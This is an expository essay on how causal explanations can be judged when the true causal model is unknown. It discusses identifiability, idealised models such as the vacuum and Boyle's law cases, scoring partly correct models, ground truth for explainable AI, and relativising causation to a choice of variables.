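# Judging explanations relative to a model when the true causal structure is unavailable

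## What it means to judge an explanation without the true causal model

A causal explanation accounts for a fact or regularity by citing what brought it about. For example, a bridge fell because a bolt sheared, or incomes rise with schooling because schooling teaches skills that employers pay for. Philosophers call the fact or regularity being explained the explanandum. They have long disagreed about what makes an explanation good, but most of their answers require it to be true. Carl Hempel and Paul Oppenheim, whose 1948 paper did much to start the modern debate, required every explanatory sentence to be true (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation*). *Position* (2026), which deals with explanations of machine-learning systems, applies a stricter standard, counting an answer as accurate and complete only if it exactly matches what the true causal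 model predicts.

Comparison with the true causes is a natural way to define a good explanation, but using it to judge explanations requires someone to know those causes. Epidemiologists, economists and historians rank explanations all the time and almost never know them. So they must be comparing explanations either with something other than the truth or with the truth indirectly. If it is something other than the truth, could a relation to that thing *define* a good explanation, or does it only help people find one?

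A causal model is a set of variables with equations that specify how each variable responds when others are set from outside. *Actual Causation and the Art of Modeling* (Halpern and Hitchcock, 2011) uses a forest fire as an example. Three variables record whether there is a fire (F), whether lightning strikes (L) and whether an arsonist drops a match (ML), each with the value 1 for yes and 0 for no. If either cause is enough, F = max(L, ML); if the fire needs both, F = min(L, ML). These equations work in one direction only. Setting L and ML determines F, but starting a fire by some other means does not make lightning strike.

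An intervention, written do(X=x), sets a variable to a value from outside and leaves the other equations unchanged. On a day with lightning, a dropped match and a fire, both equations for F fit everything that happened, but they differ on whether do(ML=0), stopping the arsonist, would have saved the forest. The explanation "the match made the difference" is correct if the fire needed both causes and wrong if either was enough, and no one can tell which from what they saw that day.

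### Two models that fit the same data

More days of observation would help with the forest, since on some of them lightning would strike and no one would drop a match. There are cases in which more observation does not help at all. Let X and Y be two quantities, each with a standard normal distribution (a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1), and let the correlation between them be 0.8. Here is one causal model that produces such data, with e standing for standard normal noise that is independent of the cause:

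Y = 0.8X + 0.6e

The variance of Y comes out as 0.64 + 0.36 = 1, and its covariance with X is 0.8, as required. Now turn the model round:

X = 0.8Y + 0.6e

The arithmetic is the same with X and Y exchanged. The means, variances and covariance fully determine a joint normal distribution, so the two models generate the same distribution of pairs. They differ when someone sets X to 2. In the model where X causes Y, the mean of Y becomes 1.6. In the model where Y causes X, the intervention removes Y's effect on X, and the mean of Y stays at 0. Eslami (2026), in *Interventional Score Geometry for Causal Inference*, analyzes a similar pair with noise of variance 1 and also finds that, under interventions on X, the mean of Y follows a line of slope 0.8 in one model and a flat line in the other.

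A third possibility is that a hidden common cause drives both variables and neither causes the other. *Distinguishing cause from effect using observational data* (Mooij, Peters and colleagues, 2014) gives the example of storks and births, which correlate across countries, perhaps because larger countries have more of both. If X and Y each equal √0.8 times a hidden standard normal variable Z, plus independent noise of variance 0.2, their correlation is again exactly 0.8.

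| Model | Mean of Y where X happens to be 2 | Mean of Y under do(X=2) | Mean of X under do(Y=2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| X causes Y | 1.6 | 1.6 | 0 |
| Y causes X | 1.6 | 0 | 1.6 |
| Hidden common cause | 1.6 | 0 | 0 |

Suppose that in one case X is 2 and Y is 1.6, and someone says that Y is high because X is high. If X causes Y, then the noise in this case was zero and setting X to 0 would have brought Y down to 0 as well, so the explanation is right. If Y causes X, Y would have stayed at 1.6 whatever anyone did to X, so the explanation is wrong. *Towards Realistic Models of Change* (2026) points out that a larger data set would not resolve this ambiguity about which variable causes the other.

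The missing property is called identifiability: the available evidence, even if unlimited, singles out one answer. *CIDER-FM* (Gao, Reuter and colleagues, 2026) calls a causal graph (the diagram of what directly causes what) identifiable if only one graph fits the evidence, and a causal query identifiable if all the models that fit give the same answer to it. A query can be identifiable even when the graph is not. Suppose that X and Z are correlated but become independent once one accounts for Y. If there are no hidden common causes and no causal influences that happen to cancel exactly, three structures fit (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Causal Models*, 2018): X causes Y, which causes Z; Z causes Y, which causes X; or Y causes both. The correlations cannot show which is correct, but in all three, changing X while holding Y fixed makes no difference to Z. One can therefore reject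 an explanation on which X influences Z by a route that bypasses Y, without knowing which structure is the true one.

Identifiability also depends on what one is prepared to assume. If the equations are linear and the noise terms are independent, the joint distribution of X and Y fixes the direction of causation unless both noise terms are normal. This theorem requires that the assumptions are true and the distribution is known perfectly. When Mooij and colleagues tested a range of such methods on a benchmark of 100 real cause-effect pairs, one of the best got the direction right 63 ± 10 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for random guessing.

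### Four ways to be without the truth

"The true causal model is unavailable" can mean at least four different things, and a remedy for one may be useless for another.

The true causal model may be discoverable but not yet known. Halpern and Hitchcock mention uncertainty about whether smoking causes cancer, and suggest assigning probabilities to the rival causal models in the meantime. Resolving such uncertainty takes the right kind of inquiry, which for the two normal variables is an experiment. *The relative value of interventional and observational samples* (2026) shows that observation alone never lets belief settle on one of the two causal directions, while samples in which someone has set one of the variables can tell them apart. But *What is causal about causal models and representations?* (2025) uses a short dialogue to show how an experiment can fail to settle a dispute. Sofia is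 certain that A causes B. Omar acts on B, gets a result that doesn't match her prediction, and is told that he must act on B without changing A. When he does, she announces that her prediction has come true. An experiment can only decide between causal models if the parties have already agreed, on other grounds, which actions count as interventions on which variable.

In other cases, the evidence cannot identify the true model. Mooij and colleagues note that the experiments needed to decide between models are often too expensive, unethical or technically impossible. Without them, several models remain consistent with everything anyone will ever observe. Matching the true model is still a meaningful standard, but we cannot use it to rank those models.

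People may also have the true model but be unable to use it because it is too detailed. The traditional example is a gas, with its countless molecules. An artificial neural network is a clearer example, since its operators can read and change every internal value. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) treats such a network as a fully accessible causal model, and explanations of it as simpler models fitted to it. Explanations can then be checked against the true model, but people still need one they can follow. The paper argues that even with full access, several incompatible simplifications fit equally well under the most common ways of studying networks.

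The last, more radical possibility is that there is no single privileged description for an explanation to match. *Phenomenological Causality* (2022) imagines a world whose state is a point confined to an ellipse. Two coordinates describe the point, and the value of one restricts the value of the other. Whether the first coordinate causes the second is unclear until someone defines what it means to intervene on one coordinate, which the geometry does not determine. *The Relativity of Causal Knowledge* (2025) goes further and calls the request for a unique true causal description ill-posed. It gives the example of a falling share price, which analysts attribute to market sentiment, managers to a poor earnings report, and institutional investors to the threat of regulation. The paper's conclusion is weaker than it sounds, because its framework makes causal knowledge relative to a subject from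 the start, and the share-price example is equally compatible with one rich causal model of which each party sees a part. Halpern and Hitchcock hold the more modest view that the modeller chooses the variables and the world then determines which equations among them are correct.

These conditions can occur together. An economy is partly unknown, partly beyond experiment, far too detailed to write down, and open to description in several sets of variables. But an argument that works for one condition need not work for the others. Physicists explain gases with simplified models when they have good reason to trust the underlying mechanics. This does not show that one can do without the truth where no one has any idea what it is.

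### Models that explain and models that judge

When the true causal structure is unavailable, for whatever reason, people use a surrogate model in its place. A surrogate can be an explanatory model, which is a simplified model that someone offers as the explanation, or a reference model, which someone uses as the standard for judging explanations. Writers easily switch between these two meanings, and this causes problems.

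Norton (2012), in *Approximation and Idealization*, distinguishes approximations from idealisations using a body that falls from rest through a medium whose resistance is proportional to the body's speed. The speed at time t is (g/k)(1 − exp(−kt)), where g is the acceleration due to gravity and k is the strength of the resistance. For small k and early times, this is very nearly gt. Saying that the real body's speed is gt is an approximation, a description that is inexact but close to the truth by some stated measure. Describing the body as falling in a vacuum is an idealisation, a deliberate falsehood in the model. For Norton, the difference is that an idealisation introduces another system, here one for which gt is exactly right, while an approximation describes the real system inexactly.

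Suppose someone explains the body's speed by gravity alone. The vacuum model is then the explanatory model, and we can judge it against the equation that includes resistance, which serves as the reference model. With g at 9.8 metres per second squared and k at 0.1 per second, the reference model gives a speed of 9.3 metres per second after one second, while the vacuum model gives 9.8, an error of about 5 per cent. After ten seconds the speeds are 62 and 98, and the explanation is badly wrong. The reference model is also a simplification, since resistance is not strictly proportional to speed for most things that fall through air.

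A falsehood that is harmless in an explanation can make a model unreliable as a standard for judging other explanations. If the vacuum model were the standard, the explanation that a feather falls slowly because of the air would be marked down, since that model contains no air. The usual defence of idealised explanations, which *Idealized Models, Holistic Distortions, and Universality* describes as the standard view, is that they distort only what is irrelevant to the explanandum. That defence covers one explanandum at a time, but a reference model has to be reliable for every explanation judged against it.

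The opposite confusion is to treat agreement with a reference model as agreement with the world. Eshbaugh (2025), in *Faithful to What?*, measured how well simple linear models could reproduce the predictions of neural networks trained on various data sets. Some linear models reproduced the network very closely but missed the predictive gains that made it better than simpler models. In several cases they predicted worse than a linear model fitted directly to the data. They may have been good explanations of the network without being good explanations of whatever produced the data, and no one could tell whether they were both by looking only at their agreement with the network.

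### The form of a relative standard

Under each proposal for doing without the true model, an explanation E is adequate for an explanandum P relative to R, where R is a model, a question, a state of knowledge or a purpose. We can call this relative adequacy. In the two-variable example, "Y is high because X is high" is adequate relative to the model in which X causes Y and inadequate relative to its reverse. The two verdicts are consistent, and neither is a matter of taste. Similarly, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* argues that researchers are free to choose which causal questions an explanation should answer, what form it may take and how to measure its errors, but once they have chosen, which explanation does best is an objective matter. The paper also concedes that nothing in the framework stops researchers from making these choices so that a favoured explanation wins. Without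 some constraint on R, relative adequacy is therefore easy to achieve.

When an explanation E of P is judged relative to some R, the main positions differ in what they take R to be. Those who hold that explanations must match the true causal structure take R to be the one true causal model, so judging E relative to R amounts to asking whether E is true. Those who hold that causal claims depend on a choice of variables take R to be a set of variables, and hold that the world determines the equations. For the philosopher Bas van Fraassen, who called explanation "a three-term relation between theory, fact, and context", R is a question, which determines the alternatives to P and the kind of relevance an answer must have. Accounts that tie explanation to a state of knowledge take R to be what the inquirer already accepts, so E must supply something she lacked. Defenders of deliberately false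 models take R to be a purpose, such as prediction or control, and require only that the falsehoods not defeat it. Formal scoring methods take R to be a reference model, and measure how far E's predictions about interventions depart from R's. Such a score presupposes a set of variables and a list of interventions worth asking about, so anyone who adopts it also accepts part of the other views.

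## The view that explanations answer to the true causal structure

If R is the one true causal model, an explanation is good because it identifies real causes. The history of medicine gives this view much of its appeal. For most of the twentieth century, doctors attributed stomach ulcers to stress and excess acid. This explanation fitted what they knew, and treatments based on it often brought relief. In the 1980s, Barry Marshall and Robin Warren showed that a bacterium, *Helicobacter pylori*, causes most ulcers. Doctors concluded that the old explanation had been wrong all along, even about patients in 1950. Someone who judges explanations only relative to a state of knowledge can agree that it was wrong relative to what doctors know now. But she then needs a reason to prefer current knowledge, and the obvious reason is that it is closer to the truth.

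### Producing an event and making it expected

Wesley Salmon, an American philosopher of science, did much to develop this view into a theory. In *The Fourth Decade (1978-87)*, he distinguishes three conceptions of explanation. On the modal conception, explaining an event means showing that it had to happen. On the epistemic conception, which he finds in most of Hempel's work, it means showing that the event was to be expected. Salmon himself holds the ontic conception, on which we explain an event by fitting it into patterns that exist in the world whether or not anyone knows of them, usually by revealing the mechanism that produced it.

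He argues against Hempel that we can have good reason to expect an event without being able to explain it, and can explain an event that we had no good reason to expect. One of his examples, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* repeats, is a man who takes birth control pills and does not become pregnant. One can deduce this outcome with certainty from the true generalisation that men who take the pills do not become pregnant. But the pills do not explain it, because he would not have become pregnant without them.

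Radioactive decay illustrates the opposite point. Uranium-238 has a half-life of about 4.5 billion years, so any one nucleus has a chance of roughly one in six billion of decaying this year. Nobody could have expected a particular nucleus to decay, yet physicists know the law that governs the decay and can describe the process. Hempel refused to count such an account as an explanation. Peter Railton, whose 1980 dissertation Salmon greatly admired, replied that Hempel had confused bringing an event under a law with making it expected, and that explanation needs only the law.

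Judging an explanation by what produced the event requires a definite account of what "produced" means. Salmon's 1984 book gives one in terms of causal processes and their interactions. A rolling ball is a causal process because it carries changes along with it. If the ball is scratched, the scratch is still there a metre further on. The ball's shadow is not a causal process, because a dent in the shadow where it crosses a stone disappears on the other side. Two processes interact when they meet and both are different afterwards, as when billiard balls collide. On Salmon's account, an explanation of an event traces the processes and interactions that led to it.

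In *Ontic Explanation Is either Ontic or Explanatory, but Not Both*, Cory Wright and Dingmar Van Eck argue against the idea that explanations are themselves things in the world, which they consider conceptually defective and a poor fit with scientific practice. One can reject that idea and still hold that an explanation, which may be a sentence or a diagram, is good because of the causes it describes.

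Another problem is that Salmon needed to refute every version of the epistemic conception, and his examples don't. He distinguishes several versions, including van Fraassen's, on which an explanation answers a question. The uranium nucleus example refutes the requirement that an explanation make its explanandum probable, but van Fraassen never imposed that requirement.

### The ideal text

In his 1981 paper *Probability, Explanation, and Information*, Railton proposed a way to judge incomplete explanations. His proposal addresses the worry that Salmon's standard might seem to condemn every explanation anyone has given, since nobody has ever traced every process behind an event such as a bridge collapse. Railton held that each event has an ideal explanatory text, which would contain the event's whole causal history and the laws and mechanisms at work at each step, in full detail. No one writes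 such texts or needs to, because an actual explanation is good to the extent that it gives correct information about the ideal text. If a bridge has collapsed, "a bolt sheared" gives part of the text, and "it was not sabotage" narrows down what the text could contain.

The best available reply to the complaint that the true causal model is out of reach is that one can know part of that model without knowing the rest. A randomised trial can establish that a drug brings about recovery without showing how. Someone who explains a patient's recovery by the drug then has good evidence that the explanation answers to the true causal structure, even though she could not write down the whole structure.

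Another weakness of Railton's text is its size. It contains everything that had any causal influence on the event, including the gravitational pull of distant stars on the bridge. If a good explanation is just a large and correct part of the text, adding the stars should improve it. Some philosophers come close to accepting this. Carl Craver, who writes on explanation in neuroscience, calls Hodgkin and Huxley's model of the nerve impulse a mere "mechanism sketch" because it gives a role to channels in the cell membrane without describing the molecular machinery that opens and closes them. Others reply that leaving out detail often does no harm and sometimes improves an explanation, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. If they are right, truth cannot be the only thing that makes an explanation good, and the view needs a way to decide which truths an explanation should include.

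### Falsehoods to be removed later

A more immediate problem is that many scientific explanations contain statements everyone knows to be false. For example, a model that assumes a vacuum cannot be part of the ideal text for a body that fell through air.

Ernan McMullin, a philosopher and historian of science, gave one defence in a 1985 paper, *Galilean Idealization*. Galileo knew that air slows falling bodies, but he left it out to find a simpler relation and expected to be able to put it back. For McMullin, such a falsehood is a temporary convenience, and scientists can test the model by removing the falsehood and seeing how the model behaves. For the falling body in the previous section, the vacuum model's gt gave a speed of 9.8 metres per second after one second, against 9.33 with air resistance included. Restoring the air to a first approximation subtracts gkt²/2, which lowers 9.8 to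 9.31. Scientists have an independent reason to make this correction, since they know that there is air, so the improved prediction is evidence that the original model had gravity right. If they could have improved the prediction only by adding terms with no physical meaning, that would have been evidence against the model.

Ilkka Niiniluoto (2018), in *Explanation by Idealized Theories*, describes a more formal version that philosophers in Poznań developed in the 1970s. He reads an idealised law as a conditional, such as "if there were no air, a falling body's speed would be gt". That conditional can be true, or close to the truth, even though there is air, and replacing the false condition with a more realistic one may bring the law closer to the truth.

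Many idealisations are not temporary, however. In *Three Kinds of Idealization* (2007), Michael Weisberg reserves the name "Galilean" for falsehoods that scientists introduce to make a problem tractable and mean to remove as their methods improve. Quantum chemists, for example, replace crude approximations as computers get faster. He calls an idealisation "minimalist" when the aim is a model that contains only the core causal factors. An example is the Ising model of a magnet, which reduces atoms to arrows on a grid that point up or down and affect only their neighbours. Making it more realistic would defeat its purpose. In "multiple-models" idealisation, scientists build several models that contradict one another, each good at something different, and do not plan to merge them.

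The true causal structure plays a different role in each case. Galilean idealisers are working towards an accurate description of it. A minimalist model must already be right about the core factors, so one can ask whether it is. Models that contradict one another are harder to fit in, because at most one of them can truly describe the whole system. A defender of the view can say that each model is right about some part of the system, but must then find out which part.

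### Keeping only what makes a difference

In *Depth* (2008), Michael Strevens gives the most developed account of how a permanently false model can explain by representing real causes. This account, which he calls kairetic, also supplies the missing test of which truths belong in an explanation.

On this view, one starts with a veridical causal model of the event to be explained. Such a model is a set of true statements from which it follows that the event occurred, with the steps of the deduction running in the same direction as the causal process. Deducing a storm from falling air pressure meets this condition, but the reverse deduction does not, even if it is logically valid.

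The next step is abstraction, which means removing a statement, or replacing it with a weaker one, and checking whether the event still follows. In *Explanation, Idealisation and the Goldilocks Problem*, Weatherson gives the example of Sam, who is vomiting after eating a carton of raw eggs bought at midday. The vomiting still follows without "bought at midday", so the time of purchase made no difference and is removed. The eggs stay in the explanation because the vomiting no longer follows without them.

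Without a further constraint, abstraction goes too far. Sam's vomiting also follows from the weaker statement that Sam either ate a carton of raw eggs or drank a bottle of vodka, which is clearly a worse explanation. Strevens therefore requires the model to be cohesive, meaning that the different ways it could be true must form a connected range from the standpoint of fundamental physics. A model that says a brick was thrown at between 5 and 30 miles per hour is cohesive, because one can move from the slowest throw to the fastest by tiny steps. No such steps connect eating the eggs to drinking the vodka. The model that remains after the whole procedure is the explanation, and everything in it made a difference to the event.

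The cohesion requirement has attracted most of the criticism. The Lotka–Volterra equations describe how the numbers of predators and prey rise and fall together, and biologists apply them to animals that have almost nothing in common physically, so on Strevens's account the equations alone give a shallow explanation. Angela Potochnik objects that the biologists who use them do not seem to think so. The review of *Depth* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews objects that Strevens requires a model to strike the best balance of generality, cohesion and accuracy but gives no way to measure them or to trade one against another. Without a way to do this, two people who agree on the true causal model could still disagree about which explanation is better.

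### Boyle's law and the missing collisions

Boyle's law states that, for a fixed amount of gas at constant temperature, pressure times volume is roughly constant. The usual explanation uses a model in which molecules never collide with one another, but molecules in the air collide billions of times a second.

Take N molecules of mass m in a cubic box of side L. If a molecule approaches one wall at speed v and nothing gets in its way, it hits that wall once every 2L/v seconds. Each hit reverses its motion and delivers momentum 2mv, so its average force on the wall is mv²/L. Add up the molecules and divide by the area of the wall, L², to get the pressure:

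P = Nm⟨v²⟩/V

Here V is the volume of the box and ⟨v²⟩ is the average of v² over all the molecules. Temperature determines ⟨v²⟩, so at constant temperature PV stays the same.

When collisions are added back, two equal molecules that meet head-on swap velocities, so the walls receive the same hits as if the molecules had passed through each other. Glancing collisions also change the molecules' directions, but in a gas at equilibrium they leave the overall distribution of velocities unchanged, because for each molecule knocked out of a given state of motion, another enters it. The law follows whatever the collisions are like, so Strevens's procedure removes them from the explanation.

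Scientists could leave the collisions unmentioned, but they state that there are none. In *The Structure of Asymptotic Idealization*, Strevens argues that this does more than simplify the calculations, because stating a conspicuous falsehood is a forceful way to communicate that collisions make no difference to what is being explained. On this reading, the model conveys a truth about the causal structure through a false statement. Strevens also suggests, and Weatherson agrees, that "zero" in such models should be read like "Brazil is triangular", as close enough for the purpose. Weatherson's example is four petrol stations on one corner that usually charge the same price. The explanation assumes that drivers can compare prices without effort, which is close enough to the truth for this purpose. The assumption would not suit an explanation of why petrol stations put up such enormous price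 signs, since the small effort of finding out prices is the whole reason for the signs.

The same goes for the gas. Collisions affect the pressure slightly because molecules have a size. By Van der Waals's standard correction, they raise the pressure of nitrogen at 0°C by about 0.2 per cent at ordinary density and by about 20 per cent at a hundred times that density. (Attraction between molecules works in the other direction.) So collisions make a difference to the exact value of PV, but not to its being *roughly* constant in a *dilute* gas. They also help a gas to reach equilibrium, which the explanandum takes for granted. Whether a falsehood is harmless therefore depends on what one is explaining. Strevens can accept this without changing his view, because once the explanandum is fixed, the true causal structure settles what made a difference to it.

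Some falsehoods are harder to trace back to a true model. Strevens discusses the gene for sickle-cell anaemia, which persists where malaria is common because one copy protects against malaria, even though two copies cause severe disease. Biologists explain this with a model that leaves out genetic drift, the random variation in which genes get passed on. No one can set drift to zero in a realistic model, because no single quantity in the model represents it. Population geneticists instead assume an infinite population. If a variant has an expected frequency of 60 per cent in the next generation and each offspring is an independent draw, the standard deviation of the actual frequency is about 15 percentage points with 10 offspring and 1.5 with 1,000, and it shrinks towards zero as the number grows. Norton holds that limits of this kind yield at best an aid to calculation, not a model that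 could explain anything. Strevens disagrees, but he too defines what the biologists do by its relation to an accurate model with which they notionally began.

He also defends what *Idealized Models, Holistic Distortions, and Universality* calls the standard view. That paper is one of several to argue that some idealisations explain in their own right.

### Grading a model that is partly right

Abstraction and idealisation deal with models whose falsehoods are harmless, but many models are simply mistaken in places. A pass-or-fail standard does little to help compare them. An obvious remedy is to measure what share of the causal claims a model implies are true.

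Suppose a forest burns if lightning strikes without rain, or if someone drops a match and no one is on watch. One investigator concludes that it burns if lightning strikes *with* rain, or if someone drops a match. A second concludes that a fire takes lightning, rain and a match together. Both are wrong, but the second is worse. In *Quantifying the quality of configurational causal models*, Baumgartner and Falk (2024) work through an abstract case with this structure, using a score that Vincent Arel-Bundock proposed. Each model breaks down into seven simpler claims, such as "lightning matters" and "lightning and a match can each cause a fire". Three of the seven are true for the first model and two for the second, so they score 0.43 and 0.29.

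The ranking is right, but Baumgartner and Falk show that the score can be badly wrong. In one of their examples, a model contains a single mistake and scores 6 out of 7, or 0.86. Adding a *true* detail lowers the score to 12 out of 15, or 0.80, and adding another lowers it to 24 out of 31, or 0.77. The new details combine with the old mistake to form new false claims, so the score counts one error several times. Their measure separates claims about single factors, combinations, alternatives and causal paths, and compares each group with the true structure. On this measure, the three models score 0.92, 0.94 and 0.95.

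A model can also avoid error by saying very little, so they add a measure of completeness, the share of the true structure that the model captures. Combining the two measures requires a decision about which counts for more, and that decision can reverse a ranking, as two of their examples show:

| Candidate model | Correctness | Completeness | Combined, correctness counting double | Combined, completeness counting double |
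|---|---|---|---|---|
| No errors, much left out | 1 | 0.43 | 0.79 | 0.48 |
| Nothing left out, two false causes added | 0.73 | 1 | 0.77 | 0.93 |

Baumgartner and Falk decline to choose, and ask anyone who runs such a test to justify the weighting by the test's aim. So even when the true structure is known, which model is better depends on what the model is for. Whether one factor causes another directly or through an intermediate also depends on which factors the model includes, so Baumgartner and Falk trim the causal paths in the true structure to the candidate's factors before comparing the two.

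These scores also need a known truth, so researchers invent a causal structure, simulate data from it, add noise or gaps, run a method on the data and grade the output against that structure. This can show that a method tends to find correct models of simulated systems. Applying the result to a real forest means assuming that the forest resembles those systems in the respects that matter, and no score of this kind can check that assumption.

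### A ground truth for explainable AI

Researchers who build tools for explaining machine-learning systems have argued for years about which tools are right, and many blame the lack of a ground truth, a correct explanation against which to check the others. Amir-Hossein Karimi's *Position* argues that the causal model governing the system is that ground truth. The paper sorts requests for explanation into six questions. Two are about what explains the data's distribution and what factors generate the data. Two are about how the machine-learning system turns inputs into outputs and how its internal mechanisms work. The last two are about why the system made a decision and why the decision would have been different had the input been different.

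Karimi then offers two theorems. The sufficiency theorem states that anyone with full access to the true causal model can answer all six questions accurately and completely, given standard assumptions such as the absence of hidden common causes. The proof goes through the questions in turn, showing that the equations and the distribution of the noise determine the distribution of the data and the result of any intervention. They also determine what would have happened in a particular case, which one calculates by working out the noise from what did happen, changing the input, and recalculating. The theorem is correct and unsurprising, since the paper defines an accurate and complete answer as whatever the true model predicts.

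The necessity theorem, the more ambitious of the two, states that a model must get at least one of the six questions wrong if it differs from the true model in even one equation or in the distribution of its noise. But the paper already assumes that any two different models in the class under consideration differ in their answers to at least one of the questions. Applying this assumption to the true model and any rival gives the theorem in one step.

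As stated, the assumption does not hold for all causal models. Let U be standard normal noise, and compare Y = X + U with Y = X − U. The equations differ, but the two models imply the same distribution of the data and the same effects for every intervention. They also agree about individual cases. If X is 1 and Y is 3, U must be 2 in the first model and −2 in the second, and both imply that Y would have been 2 if X had been 0. One can reasonably restore the assumption by treating the two as the same model under different labels, but the theorem then becomes a tautology, because models count as different only if their answers differ.

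Two further limits matter more for judging explanations. First, the theorem implies that a false model gets *some* question wrong, but the model may still give exactly the right answer to the question someone has asked. A model of a forest may be wrong about what causes rain and right about what the match did. Second, exact agreement does not allow for degrees of accuracy. If the true equation is Y = 0.8X + 0.6e, a model with 0.79 in place of 0.8 predicts a mean of 1.58 for Y under do(X=2), instead of the true 1.6. The model with the arrow reversed predicts 0. Both predictions are inaccurate by Karimi's definition.

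He anticipates the charge of circularity. He writes that the theorems describe a normative ideal, and compares the true causal model to the Bayes optimal classifier, the rule that would make the fewest errors possible on a given prediction task. Hardly anyone ever has that rule, but it defines what all classifiers approximate. People can rank two classifiers without knowing the optimal rule by counting each one's errors on fresh data. The equivalent for causal models would be to count errors on fresh interventions, which is feasible for an artificial neural network because its operators can change any internal value. The comparison is weaker where no one can intervene, because fresh observations do not help to rank models like the two in the previous section, which predict every new observation of their correlated normal variables equally well.

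Karimi's practical advice is much more permissive than his definition. He grants that exact causal models are rarely obtainable and recommends approximate ones that are "good enough" for the questions of interest. He says that explanations based on correlations may suffice if the goal is only to spot patterns or anomalies, and that how much causal grounding an explanation needs depends on what the person asking wants it for. He also accepts that no single set of variables is correct for everyone. This advice is consistent with the ideal, but in practice it makes "good enough" the standard for ranking explanations, and neither theorem defines that standard.

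### Starting from a true model

Strevens acknowledges that real science "almost never constructs" veridical models, and he calls the idea that they come first a dramatisation of how an idealised model relates to the truth. This is legitimate as an account of what makes an explanation good. The ontic view separates what makes an explanation good from how anyone can tell, just as a defendant is guilty or innocent whether or not the jury can find out. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises the question of how anyone can tell. If users of ordinary explanations know little about the underlying physics, they need some way to recognise, with what they know, that their explanations meet Strevens's conditions, and he gives only scattered verdicts on examples.

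Strevens partly meets this difficulty by allowing scientists to put part of a causal story into a "framework", which they presuppose without examining. A biologist can presuppose that foxes eat rabbits and explain the rise and fall in their numbers without mentioning digestion. Such an explanation is acceptable relative to its framework, although Strevens thinks it would in principle be deeper with the framework filled in. Frameworks help people who have most of the causal story right but lack the details, though not those who are unsure which way the causes run.

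Suppose that, in the example of the two normal variables, X is 2 and Y is 1.6, and we want to explain why Y is above 1. In the model where X causes Y and the noise is zero, the event follows from X being 2. Abstraction weakens "X is 2" to "X is above 1.25", giving an explanation on which X made the difference. In the model where Y causes X, X is not part of the explanation because it has no causal path to Y. Both explanations come from applying the procedure correctly. Only the requirement that the starting model be true can rule one of them out, and no one can apply that requirement if no one can perform the experiment. A defender of the view can consistently hold that one explanation is right and that nobody will ever know which. But people in this position still prefer some explanations to others, and they cannot be doing so by checking them against the true model.

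## The view that causal claims hold relative to a choice of variables

We can ask less of an explanation by dropping the assumption that there is a single true causal model for it to match. Halpern and Hitchcock imagine several people explaining a serious traffic accident. A traffic engineer blames the road's design, an educator blames poor driver training, a sociologist points to the pub where the driver got drunk, and a psychologist points to his recent break-up. Halpern and Hitchcock consider all these answers reasonable, because each expert uses different variables and "nature does not provide a uniquely correct set". Once the variables are chosen, the equations relating them still have to fit the world, since people can in principle check what interventions on those variables would do.

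On this view, an explanation is good relative to a set of variables if it follows from the correct equations among them. This keeps much of the view in the previous section. For example, there is still a fact about the world as to which of the two correlated normal variables causes the other. Choosing variables therefore helps only when the difficulty is that no single description is privileged, and does not help people who cannot identify the equations.

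The accident does not show that this difficulty is real, because one large model could include the road, the training, the pub and the break-up as causes, with each expert picking out the one that interests them. To show that causal claims depend on the choice of variables, we need a case in which a different choice reverses a causal verdict.

### Two rocks and a bottle

Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock gets there first and shatters it. Billy's aim was just as good, so his rock would have shattered the bottle if she had not thrown. The philosopher Ned Hall devised this case, which is a counterexample to the simple test on which a cause is something without which the effect would not have happened. Suzy's throw fails this test, even though it clearly caused the bottle to shatter.

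Halpern and the computer scientist Judea Pearl amended the test and built a definition of explanation on the result. On their definition, one event is an actual cause of another if both happened and changing the first would change the second under some setting of the other variables. With the supposed cause in place, the effect must also still occur if one returns any of those other variables to their actual values, or fixes any variable along the causal route at its actual value.

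One model has three variables, each 1 for yes and 0 for no: Suzy throws (ST), Billy throws (BT) and the bottle shatters (BS). The equation is BS = max(ST, BT). If we hold BT at 0, the bottle shatters if and only if Suzy throws, so her throw is a cause. By the same reasoning, Billy's throw is a cause too. The equation gives the right result for every intervention on these variables, but the model fits this story no better than one in which both rocks hit the bottle together.

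Now add two variables, one for whether Suzy's rock hits the bottle (SH) and one for whether Billy's rock hits it while it is still intact (BH):

SH = ST

BH = min(BT, 1 − SH)

BS = max(SH, BH)

| Situation | SH | BH | BS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both throw (what happened) | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Only Suzy throws | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Only Billy throws | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Neither throws | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Only Billy throws, with BH held at 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

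Suzy's throw is still a cause, because with BT set to 0 the bottle shatters only if she throws. Billy's throw matters only if we set ST to 0. But his rock did not hit the intact bottle, and when we hold BH at its actual value of 0, the bottle survives even though he throws. His throw therefore fails the safeguard and is no longer a cause.

Halpern and Hitchcock conclude that showing that one event rather than another was the cause requires a variable whose value depends on which one was the cause. A lawyer, for example, does this by showing that the fatal bullet entered from the left, where her client was not standing. But the first of the two models of the bottle is worse than the second because it leaves out a fact that everyone considers relevant, and Halpern and Hitchcock themselves call it inadequate. One could therefore say that Suzy's throw was the cause all along and the first model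 was too crude to show it. To resist this, someone who relativises causation to variables needs a way to criticise a choice of variables without appealing to a single correct set.

### Grounds for rejecting a choice of variables

Some choices of variables are bad because they produce meaningless or mistaken claims about interventions. If one variable records whether Martha says hello and another whether she says hello loudly, nobody can set the first to "no" and the second to "yes". In another of Halpern and Hitchcock's examples, a man's front door is stuck and opens only if he pushes hard. A two-valued variable for whether he pushes hard is enough to explain why the door opened. If any push would also set off his burglar alarm, the variable needs a third value for an ordinary push.

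A subtler case involves a careless camper who will go camping in early June unless there is a forest fire in May, and who will start a fire if he goes. Suppose a single variable for the forest has the values "no fire", "fire in May" and "fire in June". The equation for his plans then implies that someone who set the forest alight in June would make him go camping at the start of the month, which is backwards. Using separate variables for May and June removes the problem. We can make such criticisms without the whole true causal model, but we need to know part of it, such as the fact that June fires don't affect plans made before them.

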